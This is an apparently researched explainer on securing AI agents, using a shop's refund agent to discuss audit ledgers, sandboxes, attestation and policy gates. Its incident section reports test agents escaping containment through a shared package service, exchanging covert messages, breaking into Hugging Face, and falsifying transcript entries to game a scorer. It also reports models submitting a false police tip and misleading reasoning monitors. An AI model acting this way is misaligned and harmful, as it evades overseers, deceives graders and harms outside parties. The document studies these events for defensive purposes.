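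Matching records establish that the shop allowed and paid a refund, not that the customer was entitled to it.

### The agent's memory and the evidence

A long task can produce more text than fits in a model's context, so the agent needs somewhere to keep the rest. In Anthropic's Managed Agents, the session log stores this text as well as recording events. The `getEvents` call retrieves a chosen part of the log, such as the events just before a particular action. The harness can shorten or rearrange these events before passing them to Claude.

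The log survives crashes and keeps the original messages when the harness replaces them with a summary. Test code in the sandbox cannot access the log directly, but its output still reaches the log through the harness.

The protection doesn't stop the harness, which writes the events, from falsifying or omitting them. Even if the harness records every event accurately, it can alter events before passing them to Claude, so the log doesn't necessarily show what was in Claude's context when it proposed the refund. If the harness had dropped the shop's refund rule from the context to save space, an investigator would find the rule in the log and might wrongly conclude that Claude had ignored it. The harness can prevent this problem by also recording the exact context, or a digest of it, for each call to the model.

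Memory and evidence also have conflicting requirements. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, notes that agents benefit from compact memory that adapts, while accountability requires knowing where each item came from and what it later influenced. Suppose an agent stores the note "refunds for this customer need no check" on Monday, issues a refund because of it, and corrects the note on Tuesday. If the correction overwrites the original, an auditor can't later explain the refund. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, similarly notes that an audit can inspect only the memory's present state unless the system recorded the origins of its memory at the time.

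A log kept as evidence can also cause problems when the agent uses it as memory. If an attacker's instruction gets into a log that the agent rereads, the agent may read it again every time it resumes work. The shop should keep the instruction as evidence but stop the harness from passing it to the model. This is easier if the ledger keeps every event unchanged and the agent has a separate memory that it is allowed to rewrite, with each item pointing to the ledger entries it came from.

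### Entries lost under load

A correct entry from the right writer can still fail to reach the disk. Jing tested this on his own ledger, a text file that several processes add lines to. When the processes wrote one after another, every decision, execution, receipt and closing entry was present. When they wrote at the same time, some entries disappeared without an error.

| Simultaneous writers | Records lost |
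|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

The test also left 12 torn lines, in which only part of an entry survived. The program that read the ledger skipped malformed lines without reporting them, so an auditor would have had no sign of the damage.

Jing stopped the losses with a lock that lets only one process write at a time, a single write for each entry, and a command that forces the data to disk before the process continues. He then repeated the test five times each with one, two, four and eight writers and lost nothing, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

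The percentages come from one Windows machine and one file format. A shop with 200 refunds a day would rarely have two entries arrive at the same instant, so it would lose far fewer, but the fault would also be harder to notice. A hash chain doesn't reveal an entry that never reached the file, but if each writer numbers its own entries, a gap in the numbers shows that one is missing.

Ledgers also slow down as they grow. Jing's gate looks up approvals in the ledger, and finding a recent one among 50,000 lines took 164 milliseconds. Searching from the end of the file cut that to 0.83 milliseconds. Finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds, and Jing warns that an attacker could slow the system down by repeatedly forcing such searches.

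### What an auditor needs from the record

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, work backwards from the verdict an auditor has to reach. They write it as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here, s is the action, c the circumstances, ν whether the action complied with a policy, r who was responsible, and σ the protection of the evidence against alteration. The record must meet a different requirement for each part.

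| What the record must allow | Question about the refund |
|---|---|
| Recovery of the action | Which order and amount? |
| Coverage of the whole process | Were there earlier refusals, retries or approvals? |
| A policy check | Did the refund need approval, and did it have it? |
| Attribution | Which employee, agent and tool led to it? |
| Integrity | Could someone have altered the entries? |

Nian and colleagues measure separately whether an action appears in the record and how many of the necessary details the record keeps. A log with 200 entries that each read "refund tool called" covers all 200 refunds but lacks the details needed to reconstruct any of them.

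They also prove that if a policy depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can decide from the record whether the agent complied. Suppose the shop requires someone other than the requester to approve refunds above 120 euros. If the ledger stores only "approved", it won't show whether the rule was followed, however many entries it has. The shop should therefore list the fields each policy needs before it designs the ledger.

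Their integrity scale runs from no protection, through append-only storage and hash chains, to signatures. It rates only how well a record is protected against later changes, so an auditor has to judge separately who wrote an entry and what that writer could observe.

Nian and colleagues support the framework with results from three tools. The first, which scans source code before deployment, produced 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects, 269 of them critical. These findings are signs of weak security, not measurements of the projects' records, and many may be false alarms. When a later version of the tool scanned OpenClaw, automatic triage classified 615 of the 680 findings as likely false positives.

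The second tool, Aegis, checks tool calls before they run and writes signed, hash-chained entries. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 95% of calls were delayed by no more than 14.7 milliseconds. This is good evidence that checking and recording an action together adds little delay. Aegis records the immediate executor of each call but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

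The third tool is for cases in which the logs are missing. It hides statistical signals in each agent's text so an auditor can later tell which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution accuracy was only 22 to 24%. The method applies to text, so it could help identify the agent that wrote a false message to a customer, but it can't recover the details of an unrecorded refund.

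The same research group built all three tools, and it hasn't yet taken a single system through a complete audit. But the case for recording events as they happen doesn't depend on these measurements, because a later signature can't show that nobody changed an entry before it was signed, and no analysis can recover a detail that left no trace.

### Should work stop when the ledger fails?

If the executor can't record a planned refund, it can still hold back the request, but stopping after the request has been sent won't reverse the refund, even if the executor can't record the result.

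The runtime in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* shows the second problem. It marks an action as complete only when it has stored evidence, but it stores that evidence after the action. When the experimenter made these writes fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved, including some that the target had already carried out exactly once.

Refusing to act when the ledger is unavailable lets an attacker stop the business, for example by filling the disk. Carrying on is worse for payments, because an attacker can disable the ledger and then act unrecorded. The choice should therefore depend on the action. The shop can let the agent keep running tests in a disposable copy of the code, but should hold the agent's refunds until the ledger recovers. An employee should be able to revoke a stolen token without waiting for the ledger.

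A small local store makes short failures less disruptive. The executor could keep the entries for up to ten refunds on its own disk and stop when that store is full. If someone destroyed the disk, the shop would lose its own records of at most 1,200 euros in refunds. It could recover the amounts from the payments service, but not the gate's decisions.

Before relying on its executor to stop when a component fails, a shop should also test that it does. Jing deliberately broke parts of his own system, including the policy file and the ledger, and it refused to act in 87.5% of these tests.

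Writing everything to disk slows a system down. The full runtime in the fault study handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the version without safeguards. On the slower of the two test machines, it still completed three actions per second. At that rate, the shop's 200 daily refunds would take just over a minute, so the shop has little reason to give up the safeguards. An agent that performs thousands of small actions a minute might keep full records only for actions that affect other people or move money.

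### Removing private data without losing the proof

A ticket may contain an address, a bank account number or a remark about the customer's health. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) warns that logs of this kind can retain sensitive content and identifiers that link records to a person. It calls for controlling access, limiting retention and recording as little data as possible. The simplest protection is to leave out unnecessary data, since data is hard to remove from an append-only ledger.

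Storing a digest in place of the data, as in Mih's design, isn't always enough, because people can guess short values. There are only 100,000 possible amounts up to 1,000 euros, and a computer can hash all of them in well under a second and see which one matches. The shop can prevent this by adding a long random number r to each private value v:

c = H(r, v)

The ledger stores the digest c. To prove what the ticket contained, the shop gives the auditor v and r, and she recomputes c. To erase the contents, the shop deletes every copy of v and r. The digest remains in the ledger, but nobody can recover v or test a guess.

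Giving each field its own random number lets the shop reveal one field and withhold another. For the refund, it might keep these:

```
order      5083                      readable
amount     120.00 EUR                readable
rule       refund limit, version 12  readable
approver   none required             readable
ticket     c = H(r, text)            text and r stored elsewhere
```

Figuera's receipts also contain encrypted digests of the request and reply, so an outsider can't test guesses about their contents. Some information remains public, including which service signed the receipt and a reference derived from the agent's token, so an observer could count how often one token's holder used a particular payments service.

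Erasing a value also limits what an auditor can check. Nian and colleagues show that a policy becomes undecidable once the record lacks a field the policy depends on. If the shop keeps the gate's result, such as "order belongs to this customer", but deletes the data behind it, an auditor can confirm that the gate produced that result but can no longer check whether it was right. It therefore makes sense to delete the ticket text and its random number only after the period for disputing the refund has passed.

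## How did boundaries and records hold up in real incidents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike most of the tests described so far, the incident was unplanned, and the agents spent days looking for ways around the boundaries.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI. The company did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models and could redact non-public information.

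### One package service joined the containers

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had its own container without direct internet access, and no agent was supposed to be able to contact another.

The tasks required software packages. OpenAI did not want the containers to download them from public sites, so it ran an internal service, built on a product called Artifactory, that fetched packages from outside and stored copies. Artifactory could therefore do several things that the containers could not.

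| What Artifactory could do | What the agents gained |
|---|---|
| Fetch files from the internet | A route to the internet |
| Store data that many containers could read | A way to exchange messages |
| Issue administrator tokens | Control of the service itself |
| Supply software that other containers would run | A possible way to run code in those containers |

Many containers also shared the same Artifactory credential and a writable store, so the boundary between them was much weaker than it looked. When Artifactory fetched a web page for an agent, it was a confused deputy, using network access that the agent did not have.

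On July 9, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, and the agent then went through Artifactory instead.

Agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet and take over the service, but at first they didn't need any flaws to exchange messages. They wrote notes using the credential they had for installing packages. Wijk and colleagues understand that Artifactory isn't designed to stop its users from communicating, so fixing its flaws would not have prevented these notes.

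### Eleven weeks from the first file to the break-in

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 20 | An agent writes a file to Artifactory, the first known case |
| May 12 | An agent leaves a message there for other agents |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory; around this time an internal team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| June 26 | Agents obtain administrator rights over Artifactory |
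| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 4 to 6 | The agents' activity makes Artifactory fail; responders discover the takeover and rebuild the service |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start new message boards |
| July 10 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shares them |
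| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 and 20 | Another alert leads OpenAI to discover its agents' involvement, and it tells Hugging Face |

During the July repair, OpenAI removed the shared credential, blocked the vulnerable paths it had found and restricted the requests agents could make. The rebuilt service still connected the containers to one another and to the internet. Agents got back online about 47 hours after the rebuilt service started running, and they later exploited flaws OpenAI had not known about.

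OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main unsanctioned message board between July 8 and 13, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

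The agents had a reason to look for another way to pass the tasks, since 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

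### Three records of the same attack

| Record | Who held it | How complete it was | What it left uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,300 agent transcripts | OpenAI | A little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board from July 7 to 13 | When each action happened, and whether agents had altered entries undetected |
| Message-board data, with over 70,000 messages and files | OpenAI, inside the service that agents had taken over | At least 95% of the messages that agents exchanged through Artifactory, by OpenAI's estimate | Whether agents had edited or deleted messages |
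| Roughly 17,600 reconstructed actions | Hugging Face | The attack as it appeared from the victim's side | The agents' reasoning, and their messages inside OpenAI |

A transcript contains an agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. OpenAI's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. Wijk and colleagues estimated them instead, so much of their account of who acted first rests on estimates. They checked their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times.

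To measure how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had written each one. Agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but most transcripts were missing a small part of it. When a container reset, the agent's recent transcript could disappear while its messages stayed on the board. Without the board, the investigators would have found it much harder to estimate how much was missing.

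Agents could have changed the message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20, because by July 19 they had administrator rights on the system that ran Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely, since they found only failed attempts to delete messages and the agents had little reason to delete any, but they could not rule it out. Regular copies to a store that the agents couldn't reach would have shown whether anything copied before the takeover was later changed.

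The two reports also differ on what happened to the messages from before July 6. OpenAI writes that it preserved the old service's storage. Wijk and colleagues write that, according to OpenAI, the switch to a new service erased the messages. Both accounts can be true if the new service started empty and the old storage survived elsewhere. The investigators received only one transcript from before the switch.

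Hugging Face's reconstruction has the advantage that OpenAI did not control it. But the agents had gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems too, so any logs kept there need the same scrutiny.

At first, neither company realised that it was investigating the other's incident. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service and an outside account that the agents had used. These shared identifiers linked the two investigations, much as an operation identifier would link the shop's ledger to its payments provider's list.

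Even with all this material, Wijk and colleagues could not find out why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on July 12.

### Were the logs affected?

About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed contained falsified records of tool calls, all small in scale. The two reports describe the effect of such attempts differently.

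OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues write that agents used one technique "to alter outputs in our actual transcripts". They also guess that if OpenAI had used a grading model for this purpose, the model would have read "the real transcript (like the one we had access to)".

The agents believed that a model would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the task, but OpenAI had not set up such a check, so no grader in these runs was reading the falsified entries for that purpose. This may explain the conflict about graders, but it doesn't explain the statement about monitors. OpenAI may mean that no agent changed an entry after the system had stored it, whereas Wijk and colleagues count entries that were false from the start, or the monitors may use logs that the investigators did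 not receive. Neither report settles this, and Wijk and colleagues had not read OpenAI's report when they published theirs.

The reports agree that, as far as the investigators could tell from the agents' reasoning, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people. An agent that expects its score to depend on its record has a reason to falsify the record, even if that expectation is wrong.

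### Recorded in July, found in September

A complete and accurate record doesn't help until somebody reads it. A much smaller incident at Anthropic shows this better than the attack on Hugging Face.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models: exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Anthropic judges that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

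One of the forms was a tip line for the Philadelphia police. On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page concerned an unsolved homicide. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model submitted a tip from someone who supposedly remembered seeing a person near a street named on the page. The police department's systems marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the Real-Time Crime Center.

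Anthropic says the model sent the tip on July 18, and the police say Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic had a transcript of the run, so the delay came from review rather than a missing record. Anthropic later used the transcript to argue that the model was making up example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

For the shop, the time between reviews limits how long a theft can continue. If someone with a stolen token makes ten refunds of 120 euros a day, comparing the ledger with the payments service's list daily would expose the theft after a loss of about 1,200 euros. After 72 days without a comparison, the loss would be 86,400 euros.

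Reviews that do take place can also miss incidents. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. The search had left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, which contained a fourth incident from January that was found only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further incidents as serious as those four. Anthropic reported this on September 9, nineteen days before it found the police tip. The scan may not have covered the run involving the tip, or the reviewers may have judged a false tip much less serious than a break-in.

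At this scale, models have to do most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 worth of credits on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The agents made mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident they would have detected it. Using a model from another developer would at least have avoided having a model involved in the attack review it.

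A transcript can also mislead its reviewer without any falsified entries. In one of the cybersecurity incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the main public source of Python software, while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. Monitors that read a model's reasoning missed this incident when Anthropic later tested them, because the reasoning persuaded them too. The network's log of connections to public addresses would have been better evidence, since the model did not write it.

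People at OpenAI reviewed some of the evidence in time to intervene. On June 27, they traced the alert to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but they let the test continue.

### Bad containment or bad training?

These incidents can be read as failures of containment. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left access open. Anthropic believes its four cybersecurity incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access but left a route through a shared service.

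The other reading is that training had made the models too willing to cross boundaries. Of 533 agents that had already been on OpenAI's message board for at least four hours, over 90% quickly joined the attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent earned a reward by copying the hidden program it was supposed to recreate. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more frequent during one training run that contributed to the research model.

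Anthropic has moved towards this second reading. In July, it described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had treated the real internet as part of the exercise. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model barely changed its actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing.

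Comparing models in the same setting gives the best evidence that training matters. In one simulated version of the exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models always stated beforehand, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so these rates may not carry over to real systems.

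Both readings are right, because the attacks required both open routes and models willing to use them. But a company can't rely on training to make up for gaps in a boundary while good models still misbehave in 30% of trials.

OpenAI also reports, from preliminary experiments, that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold with the runtime and system prompt its customers use. Even if that reduction applied directly to the number of attackers, 700 would become seven, and it took only one agent to find and share the Hugging Face credentials.

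The scale of the attack was unusual, but the conditions for it had existed for weeks. By OpenAI's own dates, agents had been leaving messages and reaching the internet since May, and the same pattern returned within two days of the July rebuild. This makes it hard to accept OpenAI's description of the incident as an outlier that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

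### What should change, and what did

The evidence most clearly supports changing the shared service, because a stronger sandbox would not have stopped the agents from leaving messages in a store they could all use. If several of the shop's agents run tests that need packages, a fetching program outside their control should download approved packages into a store that the test containers can only read. The agents then can't write messages there or ask the service to fetch an address of their choice. However, an agent that needs a new package has to wait for someone to approve it.

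OpenAI removed Artifactory from the affected environment and is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that high-risk agents can reach. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set around the whole cluster. Other controls are meant to stop a compromised service from opening new routes out. Such controls would have helped on July 9, when the agent's direct connection failed but its route through Artifactory worked.

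The shop should also clear shared stores between runs. On July 19, agents using a different model regained administrator rights over Artifactory with material that earlier agents had left in its cache.

Anthropic has cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal. This restriction is useful even when a model isn't hostile. In one run, an unreleased model submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it by accident. Without access to the real site, the same accident would produce only an error. In the police case, the prompt prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms, so a gate that enforced it exactly would still have let the tip through.

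Both companies have expanded monitoring. OpenAI claims that its current system, which reads models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That claim is made in hindsight, and Anthropic's monitors show that a model's reasoning can mislead such a system. OpenAI also now expects its teams to pause the activity that triggered an alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This rule may matter more than the added monitoring, because in June its staff knew what the agents were doing and still had to decide whether that was a reason to stop.

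## How can anyone check that the enforcer and the ledger work as claimed?

When the shop moves its refund limit out of the model, it no longer has to trust the model to obey the limit, but it does have to trust the gate, the machine the gate runs on and whoever keeps the ledger. A second program could watch the gate, but someone would then have to check that program too, and the same is true of every program added after it. The checking can stop only at something that the people who rely on the system can examine themselves or already have good reason to trust.

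Someone checking the enforcer and the ledger can run the system and try to break it. They can also get an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about which software it has loaded. Or they can bring in someone independent of the organization running the system.

| Method | What it can show | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | How one version behaved under the attacks and faults that the testers tried | That the tests ran as intended and that the live system is the same version |
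| Hardware attestation | Which software the machine loaded | The hardware's maker and the quality of the software |
| Independent party | Whether the records agree with outside evidence | That party's skill and independence, and the access the shop gives it |

### Tests that really run

Fault injection means breaking part of a system on purpose to find out how the rest behaves. A tester might delete the gate's policy file, make the ledger unwritable or submit a malformed request. A gate that fails closed refuses the refund in each case.

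Jing's system refused to act in 28 (87.5%) of the 32 cases of this kind in his benchmark. A shop should look closely at the other four before it lets such a gate handle payments, because an attacker needs only one component whose failure opens the gate.

For a while, Jing measured 81.2% instead, although his system had not become less safe. A code change had silently disabled one of his ways of injecting faults, so some cases presumably tested a healthy system, where no refusal was needed. The rate returned to 87.5% when he extended the fault to the new code.

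That mistake made the system look worse than it was. A mistake that makes it look better is more dangerous, because an attack that never arrives looks like one that the gate blocked. In Jing's tests, some attack commands never reached the agent, one script never ran, an unset variable produced a "path not found" error, and the test program mistook ordinary words in a reply for a refusal. Each problem initially produced a plausible but wrong number. A tester can catch many such errors by repeating each attack with the protection switched off. If the attack still does nothing, the test provides no evidence about the protection.

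Jing found four defects in his own software by running the benchmark, and none by reviewing the design.

| Defect | Why it was easy to miss |
|---|---|
| An undefined variable made two parts of the code for typed requests fail every time | The gate turned the error into a refusal, so it seemed stricter |
| Processes writing at the same time lost ledger entries | Processes writing one after another lost nothing |
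| An approval covered the stated intention but not the file's bytes | The approval was valid, and only running the swapped file revealed the problem |
| An approval worked more than once | The second use looked like an ordinary permitted action |

Counting only the attacks that get through makes a defect like the undefined variable look like an improvement, because code that always fails lets no attacks through. Tests also need legitimate requests of every type the gate accepts, so that someone notices when a correct refund fails.

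Jing tested the sandbox by running 94 disguised dangerous commands in the real software rather than in his model of it. He used a separate copy of the installation because a successful attack on the live one could have destroyed the gate he was measuring.

| Outcome | Commands |
|---|---|
| The tool or command shell refused | 57 |
| The approval step refused because nobody could approve | 4 |
| The command took effect | 5 |
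| The agent itself declined | 5 |
| The command could not run in the test set-up | 10 |
| The command ran without effect | 11 |
| Inconclusive | 2 |

Only the outcomes in the first three rows are evidence about the protection. They cover 66 commands, of which 5 (7.6%) took effect. Dividing by all 94 commands would give 5.3%, but it would wrongly count commands that the agent declined or that could never have worked as blocked by the sandbox.

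The 7.6% also overstates the escape rate. Three of the five cases were deletions inside the workspace, which the sandbox allows. Scratch files that the agent had made spoiled the result of a fourth. That leaves one clear escape (1.5%), the deletion on another disk volume.

Jing's model of the sandbox agreed with the real sandbox on 89.4% of the 94 commands, but it predicted none of the five that took effect. When most attacks fail, a model can have a high agreement rate and still miss every attack that succeeds.

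Testing can only put a limit on how often a gate fails. If it blocks n random attacks and lets none through, the highest failure rate p that fits the result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is roughly 3/n

After 300 blocked attacks, the shop can rule out failure rates above about 1% for attacks like those it tried. But an attacker doesn't pick attacks at random, and the result doesn't apply to the next version of the gate.

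### A common scale for sandboxes

Vendors use "sandboxed" for anything from a restricted folder to a separate virtual machine, which makes their claims hard to compare. georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open framework from March 2026, scores products on seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4 for how hard it is to bypass. A separate granularity score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely the operator can set the rules.

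| Strength | Meaning | Example for the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | Test code can connect anywhere |
| 1 | Cooperative: the process can ignore the control | A setting tells programs to use a proxy, but they can connect directly |
| 2 | Enforced by separate software | All traffic passes through a proxy that test code can't avoid |
| 3 | Enforced by the kernel, with no way to undo it | The kernel blocks unapproved connections for the rest of the session |
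| 4 | Structural: what the attacker would need isn't there | The sandbox has no network device |

*Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a detailed scoring guide for the framework, adds that an operator can reconfigure a level 2 control from outside, but even the operator can't weaken a level 3 control during a session. Any built-in way to switch off a restriction limits the score to 1. A list of forbidden commands also scores 1, since an agent can do the same thing with a different command. The guide gives no score for human approval, because the human, not the sandbox, supplies the protection.

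Scoring each layer separately shows where protection is uneven. The cloud platform E2B scores 4 for compute isolation because it uses microVMs, but only 1 for credentials because it passes secrets in variables that the agent can read. georgebuilds says that the most common set-up is a strong virtual machine with an open network and raw credentials, and that it gives a false sense of security.

No product covers all seven layers well, so the framework recommends combining products and taking the highest score at each layer. This scoring is too generous, because an attacker will use the weakest route. If the shop adds a credential proxy, which scores 4, but leaves the old payments token in a variable, the combined score for credentials is 4 even though hostile test code can still read the token. A combined score is valid only if the shop has closed the routes around the stronger product.

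A strength score also doesn't show whether the rules have gaps. The framework's ast-probe program runs inside a sandbox and tests its limits. To stay harmless, it checks whether it can open a protected file for writing, then closes the file without changing it, and it deletes only its own temporary files. Such a test would have missed Jing's one clear escape, because his sandbox blocked writes on that disk volume but not deletions. The probe also can't detect monitoring outside the sandbox, so it can underrate a ledger that the shop has correctly put out of the agent's reach.

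The guide grades the evidence for each score, with hands-on testing at the top, then source code and official documentation, and inference from sources such as blog posts at the bottom. A buyer should ask for this grade along with the score. The first release covered 26 products and was still awaiting community review. Nearly all its entries were based on documentation rather than testing, according to TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder.

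The same article points out two gaps in the framework. The framework doesn't score what happens after containment fails, such as how quickly a company can stop its agents and replace stolen credentials. Its logging score also doesn't measure how soon an anomaly reaches a person. Anthropic's false police tip, found after 72 days, could have come from a system with an excellent logging score.

### Attestation, step by step

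Jing computed digests of his gate's code and policy before testing them, and stored the digests where the agent could not change them. If a later digest differs, someone has altered the gate. But anyone who controls the whole machine can make it report the old digest no matter what it is running. Hardware attestation addresses this because the processor produces the measurement and signs it with a key that the machine's operator doesn't control.

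Bodea and colleagues designed Omega for companies that run agents on a cloud they don't fully trust. Omega runs in a confidential virtual machine, where the processor protects memory from the cloud's operator. The language model runs on a graphics processor with similar protection.

Inside the virtual machine, the design uses three hardware privilege levels:

| Level | What runs there | What it controls |
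|---|---|---|
| 0, the most privileged | A small monitor | The memory that the other levels may use |
| 1 | The agent platform, including the policy engine and the log | Storage, network access and the agents |
| 2, the least privileged | The agents and the model | Their own memory |

An agent at level 2 has no network connection of its own. To call a tool or another agent, it must go through the platform, where the policy engine checks the call before forwarding it. The agent can't read or change the policy. In Omega's policy language, the shop's rule might look like this:

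```
allow_refund :- endpointIs("payments") ∧ functionIs("refund")
                ∧ le(argVal("amount"), 120)
                ∧ le(numCalls("refund"), 1)
```

Here `le` means "less than or equal to". The rule permits calls only to the payments service's refund function, limits the amount to 120 euros and limits the number of calls.

Attestation then lets the shop check that this policy engine, and not some altered version, is in charge.

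1. Before the virtual machine starts, the hardware measures the monitor, which means that it computes the monitor's digest.
2. As the firmware and the platform load, Omega measures both and compares them with expected values. If they don't match, start-up stops.
3. The platform checks a signed report from the graphics processor and opens an encrypted channel to it.
4. The shop sends a nonce. It gets back a signed report containing the nonce, a digest of the graphics processor's report and a digest of a new public key. The nonce shows that the report is fresh, and the key lets the shop encrypt its requests for this particular machine.
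5. When an agent first runs, the platform measures its code, its model and its policy.
6. After each task, the platform adds digests of the shop's request, the shop's own policy and the result, and returns a combined report.

Ordinary attestation of a virtual machine covers one large software image. Omega's report gives the agent, its model and its policy a combined identity, so a provider that swapped in a cheaper model would change that identity even if the agent's code stayed the same.

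Bodea and colleagues measured 8.3 seconds to attest the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. Omega can save and reuse these attestations, which leaves about 0.2 seconds per task for the request and result. Without reuse, the full process would delay every refund by about 26 seconds.

The platform also logs each call, each policy decision and each result. It encrypts log entries before they leave protected memory and gives each one a number from a counter that can only go up. If the cloud's operator restores an older copy of the log, the numbers no longer match the counter. The shop receives the relevant part of the log with each result. Because Omega writes entries in batches, a crash could presumably lose the latest ones.

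Bodea and colleagues also checked the attestation protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs about security protocols. They proved that when a user accepts a report, a genuine Omega system computed the result, even if an attacker controls the network. The proof took about 200 seconds to compute. It covers a mathematical description of the protocol, so it doesn't rule out mistakes in the code. It also assumes that the hardware's own attestation works.

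### What Omega's tests found

The security tests used five types of injection attack against an agent with simulated tools. Between 90 and 100% of attempts succeeded without a policy, depending on the type of attack, and none succeeded with Omega's policies.

Bodea and colleagues wrote both the attacks and the policies that stopped them, so a team that has to write its policy before it knows the attack may do worse. In one type of attack, an injected instruction told the agent to add 1,000 to the amount of a money transfer, and the policy left the decision to the user by asking for confirmation. The zero for this type of attack therefore depends on the user noticing the wrong amount, which approval fatigue makes less likely.

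Blocking an attack also doesn't complete the task, so a customer whose ticket contains an injection may be safe from theft and still not get her refund. The largest of the three models tested made the correct tool call in 99% of cases without an attack and in 71.2% with one. The policy raised the rate under attack to 81%, since the model received the reason for a refusal and could try again. The smallest model made the correct call in only 27.3% of cases under attack with the policy, compared with 76% without an attack.

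Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds, less than 2.5% of the time for a typical request to the model. Omega started new agents 181 times faster than a design that gives each agent its own confidential virtual machine, because many Omega agents share one. It also ran each step of a task 5 to 20% faster than that design. On average, Omega was 7% slower per step than ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than containers, but neither of those protects the data from the cloud's operator.

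All these results come from a prototype that lacked the three hardware levels and the measured start-up. The attack tests therefore show that the policies gave the right answers, but not that a hostile agent would be unable to reach the policy engine. Bodea and colleagues estimate from the overhead of switching between levels that the missing isolation would add at most 0.03% to the running time. That estimate is plausible, but the finished system would still need to be tested against attacks.

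### The right code can enforce a bad rule

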